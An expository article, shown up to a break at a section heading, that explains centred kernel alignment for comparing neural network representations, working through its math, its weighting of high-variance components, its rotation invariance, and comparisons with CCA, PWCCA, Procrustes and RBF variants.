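# What centred kernel alignment misses: changes in low-variance directions and rotations of a representation

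## What does centred kernel alignment measure, and what was it built to ignore?

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a score between 0 and 1 for how similarly two neural networks, or two layers of one network, represent the same inputs. At each layer, a neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers, one per neuron. These numbers, called activations, make up the layer's representation of the input. Researchers compare representations to find out whether two training runs of one design arrive at the same internal solution, or which layers of a deep network add nothing to the layers before them. They cannot compare representations neuron by neuron, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary and the two layers may have different numbers of neurons. CKA instead compares relations between inputs, such as whether two photographs that lie close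 together in one network's representation also lie close together in the other's.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues brought centred kernel alignment into deep learning in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). A survey, *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), ranks it among the most widely used metrics for comparing representations, and *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) still calls it a popular framework.

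CKA has two limits that follow from its definition. It weights the directions of a representation by how much the activations vary along them, so a large change in the many low-variance directions barely moves the score. The score also stays exactly the same under any rotation of the representation, whatever that rotation does to individual neurons.

### From activations to a score

For n inputs and a layer of p neurons, the representation matrix X has one row per input and one column per neuron. Centring subtracts each column's mean, which puts the average row of X at the origin. Running a second network on the same inputs gives a matrix Y, which also has n rows but may have a different number of columns.

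The Gram matrix XXᵀ is the n-by-n table of inner products between the activations for each pair of inputs. The entry for inputs i and j is large and positive when their activations depart from the average in the same direction, negative when they depart in opposite directions, and near zero when the departures are close to perpendicular. The matrix also determines all pairwise distances, because the squared distance between i and j is the sum of their diagonal entries minus twice the entry for the pair. Its size depends only on the number of inputs, so layers of 64 and 4,096 neurons have Gram matrices of the same shape.

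A cloud of n points in p dimensions usually stretches much further in some directions than in others. Its principal components are mutually perpendicular directions, ordered by how much variance lies along each. The eigenvalues of the Gram matrix, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, are proportional to those variances, and together they are called the spectrum. In trained networks, a few eigenvalues tend to be large (the head of the spectrum) and many tend to be small (the tail).

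Linear CKA treats each Gram matrix as one long vector of n² numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖_F ‖YYᵀ‖_F)

The angle brackets mean "multiply matching entries and add up", and ‖·‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Because ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ equals the trace of XXᵀYYᵀ, which in turn equals ‖YᵀX‖²_F, the same number has a second form:

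CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F)

Each entry of YᵀX is the inner product, across inputs, of one neuron in the second network with one neuron in the first, so it is proportional to their covariance. A score of 0 means that no neuron in one network covaries with any neuron in the other. A score of 1 means that the two Gram matrices are proportional, so the inner products between the inputs' representations are the same in both networks up to a single constant factor.

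The second form usually takes less computation, but the first makes the invariance to rotation easy to prove. Rotating or reflecting the feature space multiplies X by an orthogonal matrix Q, meaning QQᵀ = I. The new Gram matrix is (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, which is the original Gram matrix, so any score computed from it stays the same.

### Where the score comes from

CKA was developed from work on kernel methods before it was applied to neural networks. Kernel methods are learning algorithms that work from a table of similarities between examples, and the kernel is the function that computes those similarities. In 2001, Cristianini, Elisseeff and colleagues proposed the cosine between two such tables as a quick way to judge whether a kernel suits a task, in *On Kernel-Target Alignment*. For a two-class problem, the ideal table is yyᵀ, where y lists the labels as +1 and −1. A kernel whose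 table makes a small angle with yyᵀ already groups the examples by class.

Their version did not centre the data. In *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012) showed why that matters with a simple example in which all points with one label are at (−1, 0) and all points with the other are at (1, 0). With the kernel x·x′ + 1, uncentred alignment to the labels is only 0.71 when the classes are balanced, even though a vertical line separates them perfectly. Centred alignment is 1 whatever the class balance. On the "splice" data set, a real classification task from biology, the accuracy of different kernels had a correlation of −0.45 with uncentred alignment and 0.95 with centred alignment. Kornblith and colleagues point out that, for centred data, linear CKA is equivalent to two older statistics, the RV coefficient (1976) and Tucker's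 congruence coefficient (1951).

The general, kernel version replaces the inner products by any kernel function. It normalises a quantity called the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which for kernel matrices K and L is tr(KHLH)/(n−1)², where H is the matrix that does the centring:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

The usual non-linear choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²). Similarity falls with distance d, and the bandwidth σ sets how quickly. When σ is small, the score depends mostly on near neighbours. Kornblith and colleagues got similar results with the linear and RBF versions in most of their experiments, and linear CKA became the default.

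With few inputs and many features, the plain CKA formula gives high values even for unrelated representations. The diagonal of a Gram matrix holds each input's inner product with itself, which is always positive, and with thousands of random features the off-diagonal entries become small by comparison. Two nearly diagonal matrices make a small angle with each other whatever the networks have learned. Cristianini and colleagues noted that the diagonal carries too much weight in finite samples. Debiased CKA uses an estimator of HSIC that corrects for this, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes in a catalogue of measures that a debiased value near zero indicates no more agreement than chance would produce. The correction only addresses sampling error, so both limits described above remain with any number of inputs.

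### Three other measures

CKA's limits are easiest to see next to the alternatives, and three of them recur throughout the literature.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the neurons in X and a weighted sum of the neurons in Y whose values across the inputs correlate as strongly as possible, and calls that correlation ρ₁. It then finds the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, which gives ρ₂, and so on. The score is the mean of the ρᵢ or of their squares. Because the weights can be any size, the variance of a direction doesn't affect the score, which depends only on the subspaces that the two sets of neurons span. A variant, SVCCA, first discards the smallest principal components, usually keeping 99% of the variance, then runs CCA on the rest.

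Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) replaces the plain mean of the canonical correlations ρᵢ with a weighted one, Σαᵢρᵢ / Σαᵢ. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) introduced it in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* after noticing that many of the correlations kept changing long after a network's performance had settled. They took these correlations for noise. The weight αᵢ = Σⱼ|⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩| sums the absolute overlaps between the i-th canonical variable hᵢ, scaled to unit length, and each neuron's column xⱼ. The weights come from X alone, so swapping the two networks can change the score. Rotating X can change it too, because the formula sums absolute values over neurons. Squaring the overlaps and the correlations removes the dependence on rotation. Kornblith and colleagues showed that the result is the share of the variance in X that a linear regression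 on Y explains.

The orthogonal Procrustes distance is the difference that remains between two representations, X and Y, after the best rotation of one onto the other, min‖Y − XQ‖_F over all orthogonal Q. Its square equals ‖X‖²_F + ‖Y‖²_F − 2‖XᵀY‖_*, where the nuclear norm ‖·‖_* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. If both matrices are first scaled to unit Frobenius norm, which removes differences in overall size, the distance depends only on the cosine ‖XᵀY‖_* / (‖X‖_F ‖Y‖_F). Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, proved that this cosine can be computed from the two Gram matrices alone, without fitting a rotation. Procrustes and CKA therefore use the same information, but CKA squares the singular values of XᵀY before adding them, whereas Procrustes adds them unsquared.

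Similarity measures differ mainly in which transformations leave them unchanged. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) catalogues these invariances for more than thirty measures. The data are centred throughout, so adding a constant to any neuron's activations has no effect. The invariances of the measures that matter here are as follows.

| Measure | Reordering the neurons | Rotation or reflection | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map |
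|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | changes |
| CCA | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| PWCCA | unchanged | changes | unchanged | changes |
| Procrustes distance | unchanged | unchanged | changes | changes |
| Procrustes cosine | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | changes |

The table differs from the survey by Klabunde and colleagues in one cell. They list PWCCA as sensitive to the order of the neurons, but its weights are sums over all neurons, so reordering the neurons does not change them.

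### Why rotations, and why not every linear map

Researchers first argued that a similarity measure should not change under any invertible linear map of the activations, because the next layer of the network can undo the map. That layer usually begins by multiplying the activations by a weight matrix W. Transforming the activations by an invertible matrix A and multiplying W by A⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged. Morcos and colleagues therefore considered CCA, which is unaffected by such maps, especially suitable for neural networks.

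Kornblith and colleagues proved that an index invariant to all invertible linear maps must give any two full-rank layers the same score against any third if both have at least as many neurons as there are inputs. This is because some invertible linear map turns one layer's representation into the other's, whatever the two contain. With n inputs, centring the data lowers the required width to n−1 neurons, because columns that sum to zero span at most n−1 dimensions. Some convolutional networks have layers with more neurons than the training set has examples, so distinguishing such layers with the index could require more examples than the network was trained on.

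They also argued that how much a representation varies along a direction carries information. Gradient descent, which trains these networks, makes progress first along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so stretching the inputs changes what a network learns in a limited time. Networks trained from different random starting points end up with similar large principal components. Distances between examples depend mostly on those components, and image-generation methods make use of these distances. An index with full linear invariance ignores differences in variance, so it would score two networks that match only in their largest components the same as two that match only in their smallest.

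There are good reasons, however, for an index to ignore rotations. Any index has to tolerate a reordering of neurons, which is a special case of an orthogonal transformation. Rotations also preserve every inner product and distance between the representations of inputs. Finally, if a network's initial weights come from a rotationally symmetric distribution, such as independent Gaussian draws, applying a fixed rotation to the activations it trains on does not change the distribution of its training trajectories, whereas an arbitrary linear map can change it.

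Uniform scaling is the last transformation that centred kernel alignment ignores. The index couldn't ignore any other invertible linear map without ignoring all of them. For example, if it ignored the rescaling of single neurons as well as rotations, it would ignore every invertible linear map, because each one can be broken down into a rotation, a stretch along the individual axes, and another rotation.

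Orthogonal invariance is still a convention, and *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) adopts it as the default, calling it a "principled middle ground". But the argument for it is weaker than the theorem against full linear invariance. The symmetry between neurons justifies ignoring their order, but a measure can do that and still respond to rotations, as the one later introduced in *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) does. The argument from gradient descent is about what training is likely to produce, judged before training starts. It doesn't show that the axes of a finished network are interchangeable, and in some networks they are not.

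### The layer-matching test

A simple experiment from 2019 persuaded most users. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks with the same ten-layer design on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, starting each from a different random initialisation. For every layer of one network, they used each similarity index to find the most similar layer of another, and counted how often it was the layer in the same position. They excluded the output layer, leaving nine candidates, so random guessing would be right one time in nine, or about 11%.

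Linear CKA found the right layer in 99.3% of cases. Linear regression scored 45.4%, the better of two SVCCA scores was 15.1%, and PWCCA scored 11.1%, no better than guessing. CCA with a plain mean scored 1.4%. Linear HSIC, which is CKA's numerator up to a constant, scored 22.2%, so normalisation mattered as well. With an RBF kernel, CKA's score depended on the bandwidth, from 80.6% at the narrowest setting to 99.3% at the widest.

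A second experiment in the same work gave some reason to trust the CKA scores. When the team repeated the layers of a network eight times, CKA showed that more than half of the network was very similar to its last layer. They also trained a simple classifier on each layer, and its accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, as one would expect from the CKA scores.

CKA's lead over the other indices did not hold for every architecture. On ten Transformer encoders (the Transformer is the design behind today's language models) trained to translate English into German, all the indices did far better than chance. With activations taken after layer normalisation, a step that rescales them, PWCCA matched 88.5% of sublayers and linear CKA matched 78.6%. With activations taken one operation later in the sublayer, PWCCA matched 88.9% and linear CKA matched 95.6%.

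Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, revisited the question using BERT, an early Transformer language model. They compared five pairs of models that differed only in their random seed. By PWCCA, the seventh layers of the two models in a pair were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of its own model. CKA did better, and could distinguish the other model's seventh layer from the first model's fourth or tenth layer. The 2019 finding therefore held in a weaker form. But Ding and colleagues also objected that matching layers across seeds tests only specificity, meaning that the score does not respond to differences that have no effect on what a representation can do. It does not test sensitivity, the capacity to respond when something important has changed, and an index can score well on specificity because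 it is insensitive.

### A worked example with four inputs

A small example, which can be worked by hand, shows how that can happen. The inputs are four photographs, described by three patterns. Pattern u separates animals from vehicles, v separates daylight from night, and w separates landscape format from portrait.

| Photograph | u | v | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
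| 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Each column sums to zero, so the data need no further centring, and the three columns are mutually perpendicular with squared length 4. Network one has two neurons, X = [2u, v]. The first responds strongly to animals against vehicles, and the second responds more weakly to lighting. Network two, Y = [2u, w], has the same first neuron, but its second responds to the format of the picture instead of lighting.

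The matrix YᵀX holds the inner products between neurons. The two copies of 2u give 4 × 4 = 16, and every other pairing gives 0, so ‖YᵀX‖²_F = 16² = 256. Both XᵀX and YᵀY are diagonal, with entries 16 and 4, and each has Frobenius norm √(256 + 16) = √272. The computed score is

CKA = 256 / 272 ≈ 0.94

An unrelated feature has replaced one of the two features, but the score is still close to 1. The Gram matrices differ only in the entries for photographs 1 and 3, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, and 2 and 4, which are −3, −5, −5 and −3 in the first network and −5, −3, −3 and −5 in the second. The score stays high because in both networks the animals are near each other and far from the vehicles, and that coarse arrangement accounts for nearly all of the cosine.

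The loss matters to anyone who wants to know about lighting. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a representation to test what can be read from it. In X, it separates day from night perfectly, because the second neuron encodes the lighting directly. In Y, the two daylight photographs sit at (2, 1) and (−2, −1) and the two night photographs at (2, −1) and (−2, 1). Each pair occupies opposite corners of a rectangle, so no straight line separates day from night. A linear probe can classify at most three of the four photographs correctly, and a linear regression of v on Y explains none of the variance in v. The lighting is no longer linearly available, but a non-linear probe could still recover it by multiplying the two neurons together, since v happens to be the product of u and w.

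The other measures respond more strongly to the same replacement. The Procrustes cosine is 16/20 = 0.80, PWCCA is 0.67, and CCA, which counts the two features equally, is 0.50. CCA is not a better guide, however, because it disregards variance and so cannot distinguish a feature from faint noise. If each network gains a third neuron with a faint trace of the pattern it lacks, 0.01w in the first and 0.01v in the second, CCA rises to 1, a perfect match. This follows from the theorem of Kornblith and colleagues, since three independent neurons span the whole space of centred patterns over four inputs. CKA stays at 0.94, but it depends so heavily on variance that it can miss the replacement of a feature.

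CKA rises with the strength of the shared feature relative to the replaced one. If the two had the same strength, with X = [u, v] and Y = [u, w], CKA would be 0.50. When the shared feature is three times as strong, CKA is 81/82, or 0.99, even though the lighting is equally unreadable in both cases.

Rotating the first network's representation by 45 degrees changes its neurons to (2u + v)/√2 and (2u − v)/√2. Each neuron now mixes the subject of the photograph with the lighting. A linear probe is unaffected, because the difference between the two neurons is still proportional to v, but studying the neurons one at a time would give different results. CKA between the original and rotated versions is exactly 1, and would be 1 for any angle, any set of inputs and any strengths of the two features.

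Centred kernel alignment is therefore only partly insensitive to changes in weak features, because it weights directions by their variance. This insensitivity grows as the spectrum becomes more uneven, and a measure with a different weighting can reduce it. Kornblith and colleagues chose to make the measure fully invariant to rotation, and no reweighting of the Gram matrix can remove that invariance, because a rotation leaves the Gram matrix unchanged.

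## Why do small principal components hardly count in the score?

Centred kernel alignment weights each principal component by its variance twice, once for each representation. In the example with four photographs, the shared feature had four times the variance of the feature that the second network replaced, so it had sixteen times the weight, and the score was 16/17, or 0.94. A real layer has hundreds of components instead of two, and most have far less than a quarter of the variance of the largest.

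### The score as a sum over pairs of components

Each principal component i of X has a pattern uᵢ across the inputs. The pattern is a list of n numbers that gives each input's position along the component, scaled so that the list has length 1. The patterns of different components are perpendicular to each other. The Gram matrix is a sum of one simple table per component, weighted by the eigenvalues:

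XXᵀ = λ₁u₁u₁ᵀ + λ₂u₂u₂ᵀ + …

The entry of uᵢuᵢᵀ for inputs a and b is the a-th number in the pattern times the b-th. The second network has its own patterns vⱼ and eigenvalues μⱼ, so YYᵀ = μ₁v₁v₁ᵀ + μ₂v₂v₂ᵀ + …

The numerator of CKA multiplies matching entries of the two Gram matrices and adds them up. For a single pair of components this gives

⟨uᵢuᵢᵀ, vⱼvⱼᵀ⟩ = Σₐ Σ_b uᵢ(a)uᵢ(b)vⱼ(a)vⱼ(b) = (Σₐ uᵢ(a)vⱼ(a))² = (uᵢ·vⱼ)²

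Since the patterns are centred and have length 1, (uᵢ·vⱼ)² is the squared correlation between them. It is 1 if the two components arrange the inputs identically and 0 if they are uncorrelated. The numerator is the sum of these squared correlations over all pairs, each multiplied by the pair's two eigenvalues, Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ·vⱼ)².

The denominator follows from the same calculation. When a Gram matrix is multiplied with itself, the overlap between two different components is 0 and the overlap of a component with itself is 1. The squared norm is therefore Σᵢλᵢ², and its square root is the length ‖λ‖ of the list of eigenvalues. Putting the two parts together gives the form that Kornblith and colleagues derived:

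CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ·vⱼ)² / (‖λ‖ ‖μ‖)

The corresponding formula for CCA is the mean squared canonical correlation, Σᵢⱼ(uᵢ·vⱼ)²/p, where p is the number of components in the smaller representation. It contains the same squared correlations as the CKA formula, but without the eigenvalues.

No term in the CKA sum can be negative. If two networks match on a few strong components, those terms guarantee a minimum score, because differences in the other components can at most reduce the remaining terms to zero.

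### Deleting or replacing the tail

Suppose a representation is compared with a copy that has the same patterns but different eigenvalues. The overlaps are then 1 for matching components and 0 for all others, so the numerator reduces to Σᵢλᵢμᵢ. Before any eigenvalue is changed, μᵢ equals λᵢ, and component i contributes λᵢ² out of a total of Σᵢλᵢ². Each component is therefore weighted by its squared variance, so one with a tenth of the variance of another has a hundredth of its weight.

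Now delete everything except the k largest components. The copy has μᵢ = λᵢ for the first k components and 0 for the others. The numerator is Σ_{i≤k}λᵢ², the copy's own norm is the square root of the same sum, and the fraction simplifies to

CKA = √(Σ_{i≤k} λᵢ² / Σᵢ λᵢ²)

Replacement is a more drastic change than deletion, because the copy then contains something the original never had. Write the original Gram matrix as H + T, where H is the part from the k head components and T is the part from the tail. The altered copy has the Gram matrix H + T′. The new tail T′ has the same Frobenius norm as T, and its patterns are perpendicular to all the head's patterns. The head and either tail have no overlap, so the numerator is ‖H‖² + ⟨T, T′⟩. Both norms in the denominator equal √(‖H‖² + ‖T‖²), so the denominator is ‖H‖² + ‖T‖². The overlap ⟨T, T′⟩ is a sum of squared correlations with positive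 weights and can't fall below zero. Hence

CKA ≥ ‖H‖² / (‖H‖² + ‖T‖²) = Σ_{i≤k} λᵢ² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

CKA after replacing the tail is at least the square of CKA after deleting it. It equals that square when the new tail is uncorrelated with the old one.

### An example with 768 components

BERT's base model has 768 neurons per layer, so suppose a layer has 768 components whose eigenvalues fall off as 1/i. The second component then has half the variance of the first, the third has a third, and so on. The formulas above give the following values.

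| Components kept | Share of variance kept | CKA after deleting the rest | Lowest CKA after replacing the rest | Procrustes cosine after deleting the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 0.780 | 0.608 | 0.372 |
| 10 | 41% | 0.971 | 0.943 | 0.637 |
| 50 | 62% | 0.994 | 0.989 | 0.789 |
| 100 | 72% | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.848 |
| 384 | 90% | 0.9996 | 0.999 | 0.951 |

The ten largest components hold 41% of the variance. Deleting the other 758, which hold the remaining 59%, leaves CKA at 0.971. Replacing those 758 with unrelated structure leaves it at 0.943 or more. Reaching exactly 0.943 takes at least 1,527 inputs, because the ten largest components, the 758 original small ones and their 758 replacements need 1,526 mutually perpendicular patterns, and centring removes one dimension. With fewer inputs, the original and replacement components have to overlap, which raises the score.

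The 758 deleted components hold 59% of the variance but only 5.7% of the sum of squared eigenvalues. Taking a cosine makes the loss look smaller still. The deleted components' part of the Gram matrix has 24% of the norm of the whole, so deleting them rotates the Gram matrix by about 14 degrees. The cosine is nearly flat close to zero degrees, so the score falls by only 0.029, to 0.971. Because squaring the eigenvalues and taking the cosine both make the loss look smaller, a score of 0.971 does not mean that the representations are 97% the same.

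The same numbers apply to two separately trained networks. If both have this spectrum and the same ten largest components, in the same order, their CKA is at least 0.943, however much the other 758 differ. If instead the 758 smaller components match exactly and the top ten have nothing in common, the networks share 59% of their variance, but their CKA is 0.057.

### How Procrustes and CCA weight the same components

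The last column of the table falls much faster than the CKA columns because the Procrustes cosine weights each component by its variance, not by its squared variance. After truncation, the cosine equals the square root of the share of variance kept, so keeping 40.6% of the variance gives √0.406 ≈ 0.637.

Ding and colleagues explained the difference by considering two representations with the same singular vectors and different singular values. A singular value is the square root of an eigenvalue and measures the spread of the activations along a component. Call the singular values sᵢ in one representation and tᵢ in the other. The squared Procrustes distance is then Σ(sᵢ − tᵢ)², a plain comparison of the two lists. CKA compares the squares of the singular values:

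CKA = Σ sᵢ²tᵢ² / (√Σsᵢ⁴ √Σtᵢ⁴)

When a representation is compared with itself, CKA weights each component by the fourth power of its singular value, so the largest components dominate the score. A component with a tenth of the spread of another has a ten-thousandth of its weight in CKA, compared with a hundredth in the Procrustes cosine. CCA does not depend on the singular values, as long as none of them is zero.

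In the 768-component example, halving the activations along each of the 758 smaller components lowers the Procrustes cosine to 0.944 and CKA to 0.984, but leaves CCA at exactly 1. Deleting those components doesn't lower plain CCA either, because it averages only over the dimensions of the smaller representation, and the ten components left there all have a perfect match.

Ding and colleagues thought these weightings could explain two of their experimental findings. Changing the random seed mostly changes the unimportant components, and CCA may give those changes too much weight, making networks trained from different seeds look further apart than they are. CKA has the opposite fault and misses meaningful differences in smaller singular values, which the team also found when they deleted components from BERT.

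Squared variance is one of many possible weightings. Kornblith and colleagues noted that others might suit some purposes better, and derived a family of measures that runs from CCA to CKA. The family comes from canonical ridge, a regularised form of CCA, and replaces each eigenvalue λ in the CKA formula with λ/(λ + κ). If κ is 0, every component has weight 1 and the result is CCA (apart from a constant when the two representations differ in size). As κ grows, the weights become proportional to the eigenvalues and the result approaches CKA.

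In the 768-component example, setting κ to the tenth eigenvalue gives the first component ten times the weight of the hundredth, whereas CKA gives it a hundred times the weight. Deleting all but the top ten components then gives a score of 0.70 (computed), compared with 0.971 for CKA. Kornblith and colleagues decided against this family for exploratory work because someone has to choose κ. Choosing it by cross-validation takes a lot of computation, and the resulting estimate would depend on the number of inputs. They also thought regularisation made the meaning of "similarity" less clear.

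### Deleting the head

If the small principal components hardly count in the score, the largest must account for nearly all of it, and a published experiment lets us check this against the formula. In *Geometric Stability*, Raju (2026) built synthetic representations with singular values of 100/i, so that the eigenvalues fall off as 1/i², and removed the largest components one at a time. Raju did this to contrast CKA with feature-split stability, a statistic that compares random halves of one representation's coordinates.

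Removing the first k components leaves only the smaller ones, so the predicted score is √(Σ_{i>k}λᵢ² / Σᵢλᵢ²). With this spectrum, λᵢ² falls off as 1/i⁴. The predictions below are computed from this formula, and the other two columns are Raju's results.

| Largest components removed | Predicted CKA | Reported CKA | Reported debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.276 | 0.273 | 0.262 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.136 | 0.118 |
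| 3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| 4 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 0.031 |

The formula matches every reported value of ordinary CKA to within 0.003. Debiased CKA falls in the same way because debiasing does not change the weighting.

Deleting one component (the head) out of more than fifty lowers CKA from 1 to 0.276, while deleting all the others (the tail) lowers it only to 0.961 (computed). The head's and tail's parts of the Gram matrix are perpendicular, so they form the short sides of a right-angled triangle whose long side is the whole Gram matrix. CKA after deleting the tail is the cosine of the angle between the whole and the head, and CKA after deleting the head is the cosine of the angle between the whole and the tail. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of the two scores add up to 1 (0.961² + 0.276² ≈ 1). So for any spectrum, if deleting the tail changes CKA only slightly, deleting the head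 must lower it steeply. In the 768-component example, deleting the top ten components leaves CKA at 0.239, although the remaining 758 hold most of the variance.

Raju also reports that the Procrustes measure responds to deleting the top components much as CKA does, falling to 0.389 after one is deleted and 0.238 after two. Those values match the square of the Procrustes cosine. The definition in Raju's appendix amounts to the cosine itself, which would be about 0.62 and 0.49. Procrustes therefore does fall, but much less than the reported values suggest.

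### How uneven are real spectra?

How much this matters depends on the layer's spectrum. In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues compared small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds. They multiplied each eigenvector of one network's Gram matrix by the other network's Gram matrix, and checked whether it kept its direction and was stretched by a similar amount. This held for the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, which spanned a space with far fewer dimensions than the layer. In the 64-neuron layer before the output, this shared space had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes. A high CKA between two such networks comes from their similarity in roughly those ten dimensions.

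Raju's more recent measurements on 170 pretrained vision models include the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², which is the number of equally strong components that would be as spread out as the actual spectrum. On CIFAR-10 images, the average over model families was 52. The 768-component example has a computed value of 32, so its spectrum is somewhat more uneven than the average vision model's.

The data set can matter as much as the model. For DINOv2, a family of image models trained without labels, the participation ratio was 99 on CIFAR-10 and 16 on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images. The largest component held 4.5% of the variance on CIFAR-10 and 20.6% on EuroSAT. Multiplying the square of that share by the participation ratio gives the component's share of Σλᵢ², which is its weight when CKA compares the representation with itself. This weight is about 20% on CIFAR-10 and 68% on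 EuroSAT. These figures are rough because they are computed from averages over the family, but they imply that the same models can lose far more of their structure on satellite images than on everyday photographs without a noticeable drop in CKA.

### Why "blind" is too strong a word

Removing a small principal component changes the CKA score slightly, whereas rotating the representation doesn't change it at all. Without even the smallest component, the two Gram matrices are no longer proportional, so the score falls below 1, though perhaps only in the sixth decimal place.

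The insensitivity also disappears when the spectrum is flat, meaning that all components have equal variance. Deleting half of the components then lowers CKA to √½, or about 0.71, and replacing half can lower it to 0.50. The Procrustes cosine gives the same two values, because squaring equal eigenvalues doesn't change their proportions.

Finally, a direction's effect on the score depends on its variance after the change as well as before it, so a tail component can start to count if it grows enough. Raju tested this with a synthetic representation of 2,000 inputs and 512 dimensions, whose eigenvalues fell off as i^−1.5. The top 34 components held 90% of the variance. Raju left these unchanged and added random noise to the other 478, at fourteen noise levels from 0.001 to 50, with three random draws at each.

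CKA between the original and the noisy version stayed above 0.999 for noise levels up to 0.01 and was still above 0.99 at 0.05. It was below 0.95 by 0.20 and approached zero at levels of 1 and above. A rank correlation between the two sets of pairwise distances fell slightly sooner and was below 0.95 by a noise level of 0.10.

The eigenvalue formula explains why the score stays high for so long. The 478 tail components account for about 0.03% of Σλᵢ², so deleting them would leave CKA at 0.9998. The score falls to 0.95 when the noise's Gram matrix has roughly 18 times the norm of the original tail's (both figures are computed). CKA does register a disturbance in the tail, but only when it is much larger than the original tail.

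Strong enough noise can make CKA low even when two representations otherwise match perfectly. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that if one of two otherwise identical representations also contains strong random noise in a very large number of directions, CKA falls to the order of √(k/P) or below, where k is the number of dimensions the shared representation occupies and P is the number of inputs. With ten dimensions and 1,000 inputs, that is about 0.1. The noise makes all inputs roughly equally far apart, so the noisy Gram matrix approaches a multiple of the identity matrix, which has little in common with the Gram matrix of a ten-dimensional representation.

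### What a different kernel changes

The argument so far applies to linear CKA. The obvious remedy to try is the RBF kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), which gives more weight to near neighbours. The eigenvalue formula still holds, with the eigenvalues and patterns of the centred kernel matrix replacing those of XXᵀ, so the effect of switching kernels depends on how much the two matrices differ.

When the bandwidth σ is large, RBF CKA and linear CKA give nearly the same score. Alvarez proved in *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit* that the RBF score equals the linear score plus an error that shrinks as 1/σ². The proof depends on centring. When d²/2σ² is small, the kernel is close to 1 − d²/2σ², and centring removes the constant 1. The squared distance d² between inputs a and b is |xₐ|² + |x_b|² − 2xₐ·x_b, and centring also removes the first two terms because each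 depends on only one input. This leaves the inner product xₐ·x_b divided by σ², and CKA ignores the constant factor.

How large the bandwidth must be for RBF CKA to match linear CKA depends on the data. Alvarez measures the bandwidth in multiples of the median distance between inputs, and shows that the ratio of the largest distance to the median, which he calls the eccentricity, governs the difference between the two scores. Once the bandwidth is well above the eccentricity, they are practically the same. *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (2026) later used the same ratio as the approximate threshold. In high-dimensional representations, distances tend to become nearly equal, which brings the eccentricity close to 1.

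Alvarez compared the hidden layers of small fully connected networks on twelve data sets, training 50 networks for each combination of data set and network size. At bandwidths of a quarter of the median distance or less, the RBF and linear scores differed by more than 20% on several classification data sets, and by more than 70% on one of them for the wider networks. On two other classification sets and most of the regression sets, the difference stayed small at every bandwidth. At bandwidths of the median distance or more, the average difference was below 10% in all networks with two hidden layers.

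The choice of kernel also mattered in some of the Transformer encoders that Kornblith and colleagues tested in 2019. With activations taken after the residual connection, which adds a sublayer's input to its output, linear CKA matched 73.6% of sublayers across random seeds. RBF CKA matched 98.1% with a bandwidth of 0.4 times the median distance, but 76.2% with a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median, so narrowing the kernel did not always help.

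A narrow kernel changes which pairs of inputs count, but it does not give weak components more weight, because the distances it uses still depend mostly on the strong ones. It reveals a change in a weak component only if that change alters which inputs are near each other.

In the earlier example with four photographs, a narrow kernel detects no difference between a network that encodes lighting and one that encodes format. It is sensitive only to nearest neighbours, and in both networks each animal's nearest neighbour is the other animal and each vehicle's is the other vehicle. With eight photographs, one for each combination of subject, lighting and format, the nearest neighbours differ between the networks, and a narrow kernel detects this. Each photograph coincides with the one that has the same subject and lighting in the first network, and with the one that has the same subject and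 format in the second. The computed scores are as follows.

| Kernel | CKA with four photographs | CKA with eight photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| RBF, bandwidth equal to the median distance | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| RBF, half the median distance | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| RBF, a quarter of the median distance | 1.00 | 0.46 |

The replacement and its linear CKA score are the same in both columns. With a narrower kernel, the score doesn't reflect the replacement at all in one column but does in the other.

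No bandwidth affects the other limit of CKA, because the RBF kernel uses nothing but the distances between inputs, and rotations preserve those.

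## Do the small components that CKA overlooks carry anything that matters?

Centred kernel alignment gives small principal components very little weight. This is a flaw only if those components carry useful information, since a similarity measure should ignore random variation from training. We can't tell whether they are useful from the geometry of a representation alone, so we need evidence about what the representation can do with and without them.

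### Sensitivity and specificity

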